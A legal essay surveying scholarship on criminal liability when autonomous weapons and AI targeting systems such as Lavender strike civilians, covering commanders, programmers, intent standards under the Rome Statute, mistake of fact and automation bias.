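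In the bus case, the act is the commander's decision to send the weapon over the road, together with the launch that followed. The circumstance arose an hour later, when the weapon attacked a vehicle full of civilians. *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (Gless, Silverman and Weigend, 2016), an article mainly about self-driving cars, uses an example with the same structure. A woman touches a wire that somebody has invisibly connected to a bomb. She sets off the explosion, but she is innocent because she had no reason to suspect the connection, not because the wire acted in her place.

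Gaeta's argument is less secure on the civilian "object of the attack". When a gunner aims at a tank and the shell drifts into a bus, many lawyers would say that the object of the attack was still the tank. The defence could say the same about the autonomous weapon, since the only person with a target in mind meant to hit tanks. But the weapon's software matched the bus to a profile and steered towards it, which a shell cannot do, so in the ordinary sense the weapon attacked the bus. This part of the prosecution's case is therefore somewhat easier to make than it would be with a stray shell. A court that looked only to the commander's aim would be confusing the object of the attack with the commander's intent.

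Gaeta's argument applies only to engagements in the course of an attack that somebody carries out. If a short circuit launched the weapon, nobody would have directed an attack, and a prosecutor could only ask whether someone had unlawfully failed to prevent the launch. If a user launches a weapon and it then fails to respond to a recall signal, he has still performed the act, though his attempt to stop the weapon would count strongly in his favour when the court considered his intent.

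Her reading also helps distinguish the commander from the operator. She suggests that "directing" an attack covers every step of the decision to attack, while "launching" or "making" one seems limited to the actual use of violence. The commander who chose the road, the weapon and the type of target directed the attack. An operator who only pressed the launch key on his orders certainly launched it, but it is less clear whether he also directed it.

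Prosecutors have so far charged the users of automated cars, too. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran a red light near Los Angeles and killed two people in another car. A court convicted the driver. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle in autonomous mode killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was allegedly streaming television. Prosecutors charged her and dropped their investigation of Uber, although federal crash investigators found failings by both. These cases only partly support Gaeta, because both drivers had to watch the road and could have braked, so their fault was poor supervision. The commander in the bus case could do nothing after the launch, so a prosecutor would have to base the charge on the launch itself.

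### Can the machine be the offender?

The rival view is that the weapon performs the act. The Israeli legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy, who argues that AI systems could be criminally responsible, defines an act as "material performance through factual-external presentation, whether willed or not". On this definition, a robot acts whenever it moves its arm. Gaeta reports that Hallevy applies this definition even to a machine that a human operates by remote control.

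That definition counts everything that moves as acting, which is too broad to help a court decide whose act an attack was. A drone would be acting when its pilot fires the missile, and a landmine when someone steps on it. Traditional theories, at the other extreme, confine acts to bodily movements that a person wills. Gaeta quotes one adherent as writing that an AI system "does not act, but it is acted upon". On this view, the system's unpredictability comes from an algorithm that people wrote.

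Gless and colleagues describe a middle position. Their "thin" definition counts any physical movement as an act if another agent has not conclusively determined it. A "thick" definition also requires that the agent be able to set its own goals. The weapon over the road might act in the thin sense, because the commander had not determined that it would strike this particular vehicle, but not in the thick sense, because he gave it the goal of destroying tanks.

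But even if the weapon acted, the commander may have acted too. When an officer orders a soldier to fire, both act, and a court can convict both. The defence works only if the machine's act replaces the user's, and none of these definitions supports that claim.

In *Constructing "Electronic Liability" for International Crimes*, the legal scholar Swart (2023) argues on practical grounds for putting the machine on trial. She thinks the person behind it will often be impossible to identify, sometimes because they have deliberately hidden, and that victims should not be left with nobody to hold responsible. Her proposal faces three obstacles in international criminal law.

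- The ICC tries only human beings. Swart thinks judges could read the word "person" more broadly, but would prefer states to amend Articles 1 and 25 of the Rome Statute.
- Machines have no legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties. Swart replies that legislators and judges decide who counts as a legal person. Corporations do, New Zealand has extended the status to lands and rivers, and in 2015 a judge in Argentina granted it to an orangutan. American courts have been less willing, and in 2022 one refused it to an elephant called Happy.
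- Crimes require fault, which machines lack. Swart would use strict liability, under which a court can convict without proof of intent or even negligence. The prosecutor would still have to prove causation, which she regards as the check on an otherwise limitless form of liability.

Swart would hold humans liable alongside the machine wherever prosecutors can find them. She suggests fines as punishment, perhaps combined with guarantees that the conduct will not happen again. She concedes that many people will find a fine a strange penalty for an atrocity. ICC judges wrote in 2009, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba, that the Statute "does not endorse the concept of strict liability", but she reads this as applying only to human defendants.

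Her proposal would do little in the bus case. Everyone knows who launched the weapon, so identifying that person is not the difficulty. The army that owns the weapon would pay any fine imposed on it, and the state may already owe compensation for the strike. Swart supports strict liability with an argument from a 1944 American case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, that responsibility should be placed wherever it will most effectively reduce the danger. But that was an argument for making the manufacturer pay, not for holding the product itself liable.

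Thomas Weigend, a German professor of criminal law, concludes in *Convicting Autonomous Weapons?* (2023) that autonomous weapons cannot be criminally responsible because they are not conscious, moral agents. In *Forms of Robot Liability*, he argues of robots in general that retributive punishment makes sense only if the offender can feel punished and can connect the punishment with what he did wrong. Gless and colleagues remark that scrapping a weapon, though it might look like an execution, means nothing to a machine without a will to live.

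The best argument for punishing robots is the comparison with corporations, which many countries punish although they have no body or conscience. Weigend answers that a company makes free decisions through its managers. The prospect of a fine can deter them, and they can compensate victims and reorganise the business. A robot can do none of this, though its owner can retrain or reprogram it.

Weigend gives more weight to a theory by the Swiss scholars Monika Simmler and Nora Markwalder. They argue that freedom and guilt are statuses that a society attributes to its members, and that people may one day attribute them to robots whose conduct disappoints their expectations. Weigend admits that nobody can disprove such a prediction. He adds that surveys already show considerable public support for punishing robots, even among people who know that it would not achieve the usual aims of punishment.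 But he doubts that "criminal sanctions" would be the right name for whatever such a society imposed.

Some older descriptions of robots are out of date. Gless and colleagues wrote in 2016 that efforts to program moral decision-making had barely begun, and they expected the law to reconsider if machines acquired something like a conscience. Language models can now discuss the ethics of an action at length, but that alone does not show that anyone could fairly blame them. The recognition software in the bus case only compares shapes, so Weigend is clearly right about a weapon like this one.

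Weigend's alternative is to hold companies criminally responsible for the robots they control and benefit from, if someone in the company was at least negligent in designing, programming or supervising them. He opposes strict liability because it would discourage useful inventions. The model suits a delivery firm that runs its own robots better than it suits an arms manufacturer, which sells the weapon and leaves its use to an army. The ICC could not apply the model because the court has no jurisdiction over companies. For autonomous weapons, he prefers strict duties on development, testing and supervision to wider criminal liability.

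### What programmers control

Gaeta cites a warning by the military analyst Paul Scharre that a software flaw in one weapon is likely to exist in every identical weapon. If fifty commanders send out the same model and five of the weapons each strike a bus, five commanders have each performed an act, but perhaps none of them knew about the flaw. All five strikes result from the same mistake, made years earlier when the software was written, so prosecutors have a good reason to look at the people who wrote it.

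Bo (2024) argues in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* that programmers could be perpetrators of war crimes in their own right. Programmers partly decide how the software incorporates the rules on attacks, what the weapon can detect and how it reacts when its surroundings change. Bo agrees with the lawyers Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack that this can give programmers control over a weapon's specific actions as well as its general range of behaviour. This control begins when they write the program and, in her view, continues while the weapon is in use.

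The difference between crimes of conduct and crimes of result matters much less for a programmer than for the commander. Under the Rome Statute, the commander directs an attack by launching the weapon, so no question of causation arises. Writing code is not an attack, and as Bo points out, there is always a gap between the programmer's work and what the weapon later does. A prosecutor must therefore link the programming to the deaths under the Protocol, and to the weapon's attack on the bus under the Statute.

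The usual starting point is the "but-for" test, under which conduct is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Bo does not think this test is enough to establish the link between a programmer and a strike. It would count the software as a cause, but also the work of whoever designed the engine. She therefore draws on theories from national criminal law that narrow the range of causes, and arrives at two conditions. The programmer must have been able to understand and foresee the risk that materialised, and preventing that risk must have been part of the programmer's job.

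Whether the error is attributed to the programmers then depends on why the software mistook the bus for a tank. If they designed it to match vehicles by length and engine heat alone, the confusion with buses was foreseeable and it was their job to avoid it. If another firm supplied training photographs in which its staff had labelled buses as armoured vehicles, Bo would probably not attribute the error to the programmers, though someone else might have to answer for it. If the enemy fed the weapon false sensor data, attribution would depend on whether the programmers could have foreseen that kind of interference and protected the weapon against it. Bo also does not attribute to programmers any failures caused by unforeseeable changes in the enemy's tactics.

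These conditions are sensible, but the one about job descriptions could reward bad organisation. A company might divide the work so finely that telling buses from tanks is nobody's particular task. Bo acknowledges that it is hard to single out an individual because developers, data labellers and manufacturers share the work. She leaves their possible liability as accomplices to a separate analysis.

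What programmers can foresee also depends on how an army uses the weapon. Gaeta cites the military lawyer William Boothby's point that a weapon unable to tell civilian from military objects is not indiscriminate by nature if it is intended for use only at times and places without civilian objects. A programmer who knows about this weakness might reasonably expect the army to use the weapon only in empty desert. If the commander then sends it over a road with a bus service, the programmer foresaw that the weapon could mistake a civilian object for a military one, but did not foresee the resulting crime.

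SIPRI's *Retaining Human Responsibility in Development and Use of AWS* (2022) proposes that designers and engineers list possible failures during development and classify them in advance, for example as accidents or errors. SIPRI expects listing and classifying failures to become harder as systems become more complex and less predictable. Such a list could make it easier to prove what a programmer had foreseen, which would also give him a reason to leave risks out.

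Unpredictability does not by itself excuse the programmer. Gless and colleagues compare the maker or owner of a self-learning robot to a zoo manager who lets a tiger out of its cage. The manager cannot plead that tigers are unpredictable, because that is why he had to keep it locked up. The comparison works well for negligent homicide under national law, which was their subject, but less well for war crimes, since Bo herself accepts that a programmer's negligence in war cannot amount to one. It is disputed whether conscious risk-taking is enough, for programmers and commanders alike.

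### The link to an armed conflict

Gaeta raises a more basic objection, based on the rule that a war crime must have a link, or nexus, to an armed conflict. Under the Elements of Crimes, the conduct must take place "in the context of" an armed conflict and be "associated with" it. Programmers usually do their work in peacetime, before anyone knows whether an army will use the weapon, or in which war. Gaeta concludes that when a weapon breaks the rules because of a system failure, its programmer cannot in principle be guilty of a war crime. She adds that this is true of weapons in general. The designer of a faulty shell fuse, for example, is in the same position.

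Bo answers that programmers may write or upgrade software during a war, and that their control arguably continues after they finish programming, until the effects of their work appear on the battlefield.

The argument that wartime work can have the required link to the conflict is convincing. Suppose the enemy began welding metal sheds onto its tanks to protect them from drones, and the commander's army asked the manufacturer for a looser target profile so that the weapon would still recognise them. An engineer wrote the update in a week, and the weapon began to accept buses as targets. In the Kunarac case in 2002, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges held that a conflict must have played a substantial part in the accused's ability or decision to commit the crime, in how he committed it or in its purpose. The engineer wrote the update because of the war and for use in it. She also knew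 much more about the likely targets and surroundings than the people who designed the weapon in peacetime, which strengthens the case on foresight.

Bo's idea of continuing control is weaker. The prosecutor has to connect the accused's conduct with the conflict, but when a programmer finished in peacetime and moved to another job, only the effects of the work continue. If the programmer still maintained the system or could disable it remotely, the prosecutor could rely on a wartime act or omission and would not need the theory.

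Gaeta's objection matters even for programmers who intend to kill. Massingham and McKenzie (2021) state in *Testing Knowledge* that someone who deliberately designed an autonomous weapon to attack civilians would commit a crime under the ICC Statute. That is easy to accept if the designer is working for an army at war. If he hid the instruction in the software ten years before the war began, a court would have to decide whether peacetime conduct can be associated with a conflict that began later. The Kunarac test may allow a court to find that it can, because the designer intended civilians to be killed in a war. For an engineer who was merely careless in peacetime, the objection seems correct.

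### A personal duty to review weapons

Gaeta mentions a possible way around the problem, based on Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. The article requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Gaeta suggests that lawyers might read this duty as also applying to the individuals involved in the process. A person who seriously violated it could then be criminally responsible for failing to determine that the weapon was unlawful. She presents this as a hypothesis that others still have to examine.

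This approach is appealing because it would hold developers and officials responsible for what they actually do in peacetime, such as conducting a bad review, without treating them as if they had directed the attack. In the bus case, a prosecutor could investigate an official who never asked how often the weapon confused buses with tanks before approving it for use near civilian traffic.

But a failure to review a weapon in peacetime has no obvious link to an armed conflict. Reading Article 36 as a duty on individuals would make their conduct unlawful without making it a war crime. The Rome Statute contains no such offence, so states would have to create one by treaty or in their own criminal codes. A national offence seems more realistic, since a parliament can punish reckless weapons testing without calling it a war crime.

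The content of the duty to review weapons is also uncertain. According to SIPRI, the duty binds only the parties to Additional Protocol I, and there are few if any internationally agreed standards on how to carry out a review. Systems that keep learning may need frequent or even continuous review. Lawyers broadly agree that a modification should trigger a new review if it changes the weapon's behaviour in a way that affects legal compliance, but they do not know how to identify such a modification. The looser tank profile might have been one. A court could hardly imprison an engineer for missing a review when experts cannot say whether it was required.

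Reviews can help a prosecutor even if nobody is personally liable for doing them badly. Massingham and McKenzie argue that a review can be evidence of the user's intent, because a conviction at the ICC depends on what the accused knew about how the weapon worked. A commander who had read in a review that the weapon often mistook buses for tanks could not easily claim to have been surprised. Gaeta similarly thinks that a user might have the necessary intent if he uses a weapon that has already carried out unintended attacks. *I Plead Ignorance* (2026), however, argues that modern AI is so unpredictable and unintuitive that users can remain ignorant of the risk even after an earlier strike has killed civilians.

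## Intent, knowledge and mistake when AI selects the target

A commander who has read that his weapon sometimes mistakes buses for tanks knows that using it puts civilians at risk. Whether using it makes him a war criminal depends on how certain of the harm he must be for a court to treat it as intended. Judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted that someone who knowingly risks civilian lives can be guilty of attacking civilians. The ICC requires him to be almost certain that the harm will occur, and he seldom will be if the weapon usually works.

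### Article 30 of the Rome Statute

Article 30 requires the accused to have acted with "intent and knowledge" for every crime in the Statute, unless another provision sets a different mental element. The meaning of those words depends on which part of the crime they apply to.

| Part of the crime | What the accused must have had in mind | In the bus case |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | He means to engage in it | The commander meant to launch the weapon |
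| Circumstance | He is aware that it exists | He would have to be aware that the target was a civilian bus |
| Consequence | He means to cause it, or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events" | The passengers' deaths, which the ICC crime of attacking civilians does not require |

If the attack is the commander's own act, as Gaeta argues, he plainly meant to carry it out. His defence is that he did not know about the bus. The wording on circumstances fits his case badly. A rifleman either knows or doesn't know that the man in his sights is a civilian, but when the commander launched the weapon, there was not yet an attack on a bus for him to be aware of. A court would have to consider what he knew about an event an hour away. It would probably borrow the test for consequences and ask whether he was aware that the weapon would attack civilians in the ordinary course of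 events.

The Elements of Crimes also require that the accused intended civilians to be the object of the attack, and scholars disagree about how strictly to read this. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, describes two positions. Héctor Olásolo thinks it is enough that the attacker accepts harm to civilians as a necessary consequence of pursuing another aim, while Kai Ambos thinks the attacker must be aiming at civilians. For example, a commander who wants to destroy one tank might order his weapon to hit every large vehicle on the road, knowing that most of them are buses. Olásolo would say that he intends to attack civilians, but Ambos might not, because killing the passengers does not help the commander achieve his aim. Olásolo's reading fits Article 30 better, since the article treats awareness that a result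 will occur as a form of intent.

### Using a learning system to kill on purpose

Greipl (2023), in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*, examines people who use AI to commit a crime deliberately, whereas most writing on the responsibility gap concerns accidents. She focuses on systems that learn from data, because their users often cannot predict exactly what the system will do or explain afterwards why it did it. In her first example, a soldier activates such a weapon to kill a wounded enemy, whom the law protects, and the wounded man dies.

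Most lawyers think the soldier meets the mental requirement because he wanted the death and brought it about. A person can intend a result without being confident of achieving it. But Article 30 requires intent "and" knowledge, and a minority of scholars conclude that the soldier must also have been aware that the death would occur in the ordinary course of events. If nobody can predict how the weapon will behave on a battlefield, he may have lacked that awareness, and on this reading he could not be convicted even though he wanted the death.

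Greipl regards this outcome as undesirable, and the minority reading would have odd results even in cases that don't involve AI. A sniper who shoots at a wounded man from a distance at which he usually misses does not know that the man will die, but nobody would acquit him if he killed him. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, avoids this problem because he interprets the "and" as indicating only that the mental element has two parts, will and awareness, and that a particular crime may require one or both.

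In Greipl's second, more difficult example, the soldier wants to kill one wounded man, but the weapon kills another. On the usual view, the soldier is guilty of attempting to kill the first man. National laws differ on the second. English and Italian law generally treat his death as an intentional killing, because the soldier wanted to kill a human being and did. German courts would treat it as a negligent killing. Greipl thinks the German solution suits the Rome Statute better, because judges must interpret its definitions of crimes strictly and resolve doubts in favour of the accused. But the ICC does not punish negligence, so under that solution nobody would be held responsible for the second man's death.

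This matters less for the ICC crime of attacking civilians, which does not require a death. Coco notes that a person who attacks one civilian while believing the machine is targeting another still intends to attack a civilian.

### Near-certainty at the ICC, recklessness in The Hague's older court

The ICC began with a lower standard. In 2007 the pre-trial judges in the Lubanga case held that Article 30 covers a person who knows that his conduct may result in a crime and accepts or reconciles himself to that outcome. Lawyers in the civil-law tradition call this *dolus eventualis*. It is close to recklessness, though Jain, following another scholar, distinguishes accepting a risk from being indifferent to it.

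Two years later, different pre-trial judges rejected this in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba. They held that the accused must have regarded the result as virtually certain, not just possible or even probable. The judges in the later stages of the Lubanga case agreed. When the ICC convicted Germain Katanga in 2014, the trial judges explained that the accused must find it "nigh on impossible" to imagine that the result will not occur. A minority of scholars still think Article 30 covers some conscious risk-taking, but the text weighs against this reading, since it refers to a result that "will" occur, not one that may.

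The Yugoslavia tribunal worked from a different text, Additional Protocol I, under which it is a grave breach to make civilians the object of attack "wilfully". The ICRC's 1987 commentary explains that this word covers recklessness, the attitude of someone who is not certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening". The word does not cover ordinary negligence, where a person fails to think about what he is doing.

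The tribunal adopted this definition in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb corps that besieged Sarajevo, and its appeal judges confirmed it in 2006. One incident in the case was a shell that hit the Markale open-air market on 5 February 1994 and killed more than sixty people. After hearing experts on the direction of fire, a majority of the judges concluded that the shell came from territory held by Galić's corps and that the crew had aimed it at the market. There was no military target nearby, so they found that the attackers had targeted civilians intentionally or recklessly, and did not have to decide which.

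The tribunal was less consistent about whether the attacker had to know that his victims were civilians. The Galić trial judges thought it enough that he should have known, which is close to negligence. Jain shows that other judges at the tribunal required it to have been impossible for him not to know.

In his later article on modes of liability, Coco discusses a general who, under pressure to produce results, sends an autonomous weapon into a city although he knows it has mistaken civilians for combatants before. The weapon destroys a school. Coco thinks a court applying the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard could convict the general as a principal perpetrator. At the ICC, the prosecutor would have to prove that the general was practically certain the weapon would strike civilians, and a few earlier errors would rarely be enough to prove that.

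### Indiscriminate attacks that are hard to prosecute

Wilt (2021), in *Towards a Better Understanding*, points out that the term "indiscriminate attack" covers different states of mind. An attacker may want to kill civilians, be callously indifferent to whether they die, or aim at a military target while knowing that the civilian toll will be excessive. The Rome Statute's crimes of unlawful attack do not clearly cover callous indifference. A mortar crew that shells a town because there may be a headquarters somewhere in it, and does not care who else is there, may be neither aiming at civilians nor certain of hitting them. The same is true of a commander who launches a tank-hunting weapon over a busy road after it mistook one bus in ten for a tank in tests.

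ICC judges narrowed this gap a little in the cases of Katanga and Bosco Ntaganda, another Congolese militia leader, by accepting the indiscriminate nature of an attack as evidence of intent. Coco adds that the accused must at least have been aware of civilians in the area.

An American air strike in 2015 raised the question of whether a mistaken attack can be a war crime, although no AI was involved. The strike destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The Pentagon found that the crew had attacked the wrong building after a long series of errors, and it disciplined sixteen people administratively. Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016) identified the accidental nature of the killing as the obstacle to a prosecution. Human Rights Watch had written to the US defence secretary, in a letter quoted in *Recklessness,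 Intent, and War Crimes* (2021), that people who commit serious violations "intentionally or recklessly" are responsible for war crimes. The two views rely on different standards of fault, so a court could accept all the Pentagon's findings and still have to choose between them.

Marta Bo's *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021) addresses the same problem for AI, focusing on semi-autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. According to a summary by the Asser Institute (2021), she argues that courts should count some risk-taking as intent, so that they can convict a person who knowingly accepts the risk of killing civilians in an AI-supported attack.

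The ICC could not easily adopt a lower mental standard without amending the Statute. Article 30 lets other provisions set a different standard, but the Katanga judges held that the word "intentionally" in the crime of attacking civilians does not do so. The court would have to abandon either that ruling or its insistence on virtual certainty, and either change would widen a crime that it must interpret strictly. Bo also expects a lower standard to be of limited help. She thinks a prosecutor could not prove even *dolus eventualis* in most situations where people work with these systems, because the machine affects what its users notice.

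### What the commander must have known

According to Jain, the soldiers who fall into the responsibility gap are those who have reason to doubt the system but are not certain that it will fail. He thinks the rules of evidence can bring some of them within the definition of intent.

Courts cannot observe what an accused person was thinking, so they infer it. If a man stabs someone in the stomach, judges reason that any sensible person would know this can kill, so the man knew it too and intended the death. The Elements of Crimes expressly allow such inferences. In the Ntaganda case, the ICC's trial judges required proof that a reasonable person "could not have believed" that the victim was a fighter. Jain would apply the same reasoning to a soldier who uses an autonomous system. The court would consider the system's past performance and limits, where the soldier used it and what precautions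 he took. If he must have known that it would attack civilians, the court could presume that he intended the attack, unless he produced contrary evidence.

If the weapon had hit buses on three of its last five flights and the commander sent it to circle over a bus station, he would struggle to convince a court that he expected it to find tanks. One misidentified bus in a thousand flights would prove very little. Jain accepts that the method works only in extreme cases, because the test is what a reasonable military commander must have known, which is much stricter than what he should have known. He also notes that international judges have usually had more direct evidence. In the Ntaganda case, they relied on an order they understood as a call to attack the whole Lendu community, including civilians. With an autonomous weapon, such evidence may well help the defence, for example if the stored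 instruction was to attack tanks.

Coco mentions a related dispute about how well users must understand the technology. One could expect them to know in detail how the system works, but few soldiers would meet that standard. Citing SIPRI, he notes the alternative of judging users by what they knew about the system's likely effects in the place where they used it. This seems fairer. A commander would need to know that the weapon confuses buses with tanks, but not why it does, so he could not excuse himself by saying that he does not understand neural networks.

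Critics say that Jain's method turns recklessness into intent. He admits that it does in the worst cases, but doubts that the boundary between the two was ever clear. If a soldier who is 100% certain that the system will attack a civilian target intends the attack, he sees little sense in acquitting one who is 99%, 95% or 90% certain. This is persuasive for such cases, but most users of a working system are fairly confident that the target is lawful.

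### A system that is wrong one time in ten

In a hypothetical example, an army uses a decision-support system to identify enemy fighters. Of every ten people the system marks, nine are fighters and one is a civilian, and the officers cannot tell which. They carry out 100 strikes, each on a different person, and an error in one strike does not change the chance of an error in another.

In any single strike, the chance that the target is a civilian is 10%. The chance that all 100 targets are fighters is 0.9 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 0.003%. The chance of at least one error is therefore

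1 − 0.9^100 ≈ 99.997%.

On average, ten of the 100 people will be civilians. The probability of at least one error passes 50% after seven strikes and 99% after 44.

The officer who approves the thirty-seventh strike can truthfully say that his target was probably a fighter, but the commander who ordered all 100 strikes cannot truthfully say that he expected every one to hit a fighter. If both know the error rate, the standards apply to them as follows.

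| Standard | Officer who approves one strike | Commander who orders all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of attacking civilians | Not met | Not met |
| Virtual certainty (ICC) | Not met, since the risk is 10% | Met only if the court considers the strikes together |
| *Dolus eventualis* | Met if he accepts that this target may be a civilian | Met if he accepts that some targets will be civilians |
| Recklessness (Yugoslavia tribunal) | Met if a 10% risk was unjustified | Met on the same condition |
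| Negligence (not enough at either court) | Met if a careful officer would have checked further | Met if a careful commander would have ordered more checks |

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I bears on whether a 10% risk is justified. It requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but sets no threshold for that doubt. An officer who could have reduced the risk with ten minutes of drone footage but chose not to would have a weak defence under the recklessness standard.

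At the ICC, the outcome for the commander depends on whether the court assesses his knowledge for each attack or for the campaign as a whole. The Elements of Crimes require that the accused directed "an attack", in the singular. According to *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects and Criminal Accountability*, both humanitarian law and criminal law emphasize the decision to attack, judged by the circumstances at the time. On that view, a court would examine each of the 100 decisions, each with a 10% risk that the target was a civilian. A prosecutor could reply that the commander made only one decision, to carry out the whole series, and that Article 8 of the Statute refers to "attacks" in the plural. It would not matter that he did not know which targets were civilians, since the law protects all civilians equally.

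The prosecutor's argument has a serious flaw, because even a much more careful army would reach virtual certainty if it fought for long enough. Suppose the army makes its system ten times as accurate, cutting the error rate to one in a hundred. The chance of at least one error in 100 strikes falls to about 63%, well short of virtual certainty, but over 1,000 strikes it rises to 99.996%. The same is true of ordinary artillery, because any general who starts a long war knows that his troops will attack some civilians by mistake. If that knowledge amounted to intent, no one could wage a long war without committing a war crime.

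A court should therefore generally look at each attack separately. There is a good case for an exception when one decision releases many strikes and nobody reviews them afterwards. A commander who launches 100 autonomous weapons, knowing that each has a 10% chance of striking a civilian vehicle, has made a single decision to attack and knows that the attack will almost certainly hit civilians. With a decision-support system, other officers still have to approve each strike, so their knowledge matters too. Even with the exception, the prosecutor would need Olásolo's reading of intent, because this commander does not want to hit civilians.

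The figure of 99.997% also depends on the errors being independent, and software tends to repeat its mistakes. If the system marks civil defence workers as fighters because they carry radios, its errors will cluster on days when the army operates near rescue stations. The average could still be ten errors in 100 strikes, but long runs without an error would become more likely, and a defence lawyer would have grounds to dispute that an error in any particular series was virtually certain.

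### Lavender and the Gospel

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call on Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and that the army approved its wide use after staff checked a sample of several hundred and found the system about 90% accurate. One officer said he spent about twenty seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the target was a man. According to the same outlets, another system, the Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures as targets.

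The Israeli military rejected this account, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal conditions.

The two accounts raise different legal questions. If the officers are right, the men who approved targets in twenty seconds may well have believed what the system showed them, in which case they lacked the knowledge the ICC requires. The commanders who approved the system knew more, because they had accepted that roughly one in ten people it marked was not a militant. That could amount to recklessness at the Yugoslavia tribunal. At the ICC, a prosecutor would face the problem of single attacks and campaigns. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War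 Crimes*, favour applying command responsibility to the use of AI for selecting targets. If the military is right, the 10% is the error rate of a preliminary list, and what matters is how many errors remained after the analysts checked it.

The word "accurate" can be misleading. In another invented example, a city has 100,000 adults, of whom 2,000 are fighters, and a system classifies 90% of each group correctly. It marks 1,800 fighters but also 9,800 civilians, so about 84% of the people on its list are civilians. A commander who hears that a system is 90% accurate still needs to know what share of the people on its list are civilians, and a prosecutor would want to find out whether he asked.

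The officers also alleged that the army was willing to kill fifteen or twenty civilians in a strike on a single junior militant. The military replied that its procedures require a separate assessment of expected civilian harm for each target. The allegation concerns proportionality, and ignorance about the AI would be a poor defence to it. Someone who approves a strike on a family home after seeing an estimate of the civilian deaths knows that civilians will die, even if he is wrong about the militant. The dispute would then be about whether he knew that the harm was clearly excessive.

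### Honest mistakes

The usual defence in such cases is mistake of fact. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it negates the mental element, as when someone attacks a civilian he believes to be a combatant. Coco stresses that the mistake does not have to be reasonable. A commander who sincerely believed that no buses used the road lacks the required knowledge, even if the belief was foolish. He must really have believed it, though, and judges may conclude that he is lying if the claimed belief is absurd.

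An honest mistake can also defeat a charge of recklessness. If the commander never realised that the weapon might attack a bus, he did not consciously take that risk, and he could be held liable only under a negligence standard.

Whether the state has broken the law is a separate question, and Jain disagrees with Gaeta and Bo about how reasonable mistakes affect the answer. Most lawyers see the ban on attacking civilians as an obligation of result, which a state breaches whenever its forces attack civilians outside the recognised exceptions. Jain treats it more like an obligation of means, which a state fulfils by making a proper effort, and he applies this view to mistakes arising from autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. Gaeta and Bo prefer the traditional reading, partly because these rules exist to give the victims of war the greatest possible protection.

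If the commander's belief was honest but careless, both sides would say that the state violated the ban, but the ICC would still acquit him. In his 2021 chapter, Jain recommended relying on the responsibility of states and other warring parties where no one can be held criminally responsible. His later view of mistakes limits that remedy to cases where someone acted unreasonably.

*Mistakes in War* (2024) recounts several American strikes that officials described as mistakes or accidents. In August 2021 a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including an aid worker and seven children from his family. The Pentagon called it a tragic mistake, which leaves open whether the people who chose the target had checked it properly. In *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) disputes that mistakes in war, with or without AI, must always leave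 an accountability gap.

### Automation bias

Coco is particularly concerned with mistakes that people make because they trust a machine. On 22 March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence system misidentified a British Tornado aircraft as an Iraqi missile. The crew had about a minute to decide and could have overruled the system. Partly because of poor training, they accepted the identification and shot down the aircraft, killing both men on board. By contrast, when Soviet computers signalled incoming American missiles in 1983, the officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and held back.

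Experiments in aviation suggest that Petrov was unusual. People who used an automated system performed better than people who worked alone while the system worked properly, but worse when it made an error, although they were free to ignore it. Pilots put too much trust in automated systems, such as those that detect engine fires, even after researchers had told them the systems could fail. People may follow a wrong recommendation, or fail to notice a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

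According to Coco, people rely on a machine more when they have little to do themselves, when it has been reliable, and when they are busy with other tasks. In combat, operators are also under stress, and a junior operator in a military hierarchy may hesitate to contradict an expensive system. Because reliability makes people less watchful, improving a system can make its remaining errors harder to catch. An operator who has seen 999 correct identifications has little reason to look closely at the next one, even though it may be wrong.

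Coco considers a drone that misidentifies a civilian car as a military vehicle. The operator either authorises the strike or, if the drone can attack by itself, decides not to stop it. In both cases, because he trusted the machine, he probably did not know the car was civilian and therefore did not intend to attack a civilian object. A person in the loop can thus approve an unlawful strike in good faith. The operator may not even have been aware of a risk, which is why Bo doubts that *dolus eventualis* would close the gap.

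The crime of disproportionate attack is no easier to prove. The Elements of Crimes require that the accused personally judged the expected civilian harm to be clearly excessive. An operator who relied on the AI's estimate probably made no such judgment.

Tim McFarland has suggested treating an operator as knowing what he deliberately avoided finding out. This is called wilful blindness, and English law accepts it as a form of knowledge in some cases. It would apply to an officer who suspects that a targeted vehicle is a bus and switches off the camera so that he can deny having seen it. Coco notes that no ICC judgment has adopted the idea, and that a court might still find that the officer did not intend to attack civilians. Wilful blindness would also do little about automation bias, because an operator with that bias typically suspects nothing.

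Coco therefore suggests that legislators consider crimes of negligence for people who use these weapons, with lower sentences than for intentional crimes, or even strict liability. The American scholar Jens Ohlin has proposed a separate offence of recklessly committing an international crime, which would cover the general who ignored earlier errors but not an operator who noticed nothing. A negligence offence would cover the operator too, but it could be unfair to him. If his superiors gave him eighty targets an hour and a screen that showed only the machine's conclusion, most of the fault is theirs, so the offence would also have to cover the people who set the workload and approved the screen.

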